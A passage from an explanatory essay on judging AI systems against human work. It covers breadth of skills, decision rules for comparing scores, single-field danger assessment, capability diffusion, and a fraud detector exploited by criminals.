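The case for keeping human work as the yardstick is strongest when the work can't be split. A nurse may have to notice a symptom, calm a frightened patient and adjust a drip within the same minute. Breadth also matters to a government asking whether its economy would still need human workers, because a system could be far ahead at most tasks and still depend on people for a few essential ones. A collection of specialist systems needs a way to choose which one should handle an unfamiliar problem, and making that choice is itself a fairly general skill. Goldfeder and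 colleagues expect engineers to design this coordination, which may work well for predictable tasks but is harder when nobody knows what will come up.

### Choosing a rule for the decision

A hospital that wants a system to read scans needs to know how well the system performs on the hospital's own patients and which cancers it tends to miss. The system's score on law exams is irrelevant. A company that wants to replace a whole team, leaving no one to help, has to check how the system performs on every essential task the team does. A company that only wants to assign each task to whoever does it best can compare results task by task.

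Someone assessing danger may need to look at a single field. Suppose the first task is breaking into computer networks, and the system scores 99, 20 and 20. Its average is 46, it wins one task in three, and it fails dominance and the worst-result rule. People are ahead by all of these rules, but the system's low scores on the other two tasks don't make it any worse at breaking into networks. A low score on another task is reassuring only if an attack needs that skill and no human accomplice can supply it.

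A system may not have to outperform people at a harmful task to be dangerous. If only a few thousand specialists can do something harmful, a program that does it slightly worse could still be a serious threat once millions of people can use it. In that case, the number of people who gain the ability matters more than whether the program is superhuman.

A bank might buy a fraud detector that catches more fraud than its human staff do. If criminals find one kind of transaction that the detector always approves, they will use it repeatedly, and the detector's past average performance will be a poor guide to the bank's future losses. The bank needs people to look for such weaknesses before criminals find them, and it may want to keep some human checks even if the staff are worse on average.
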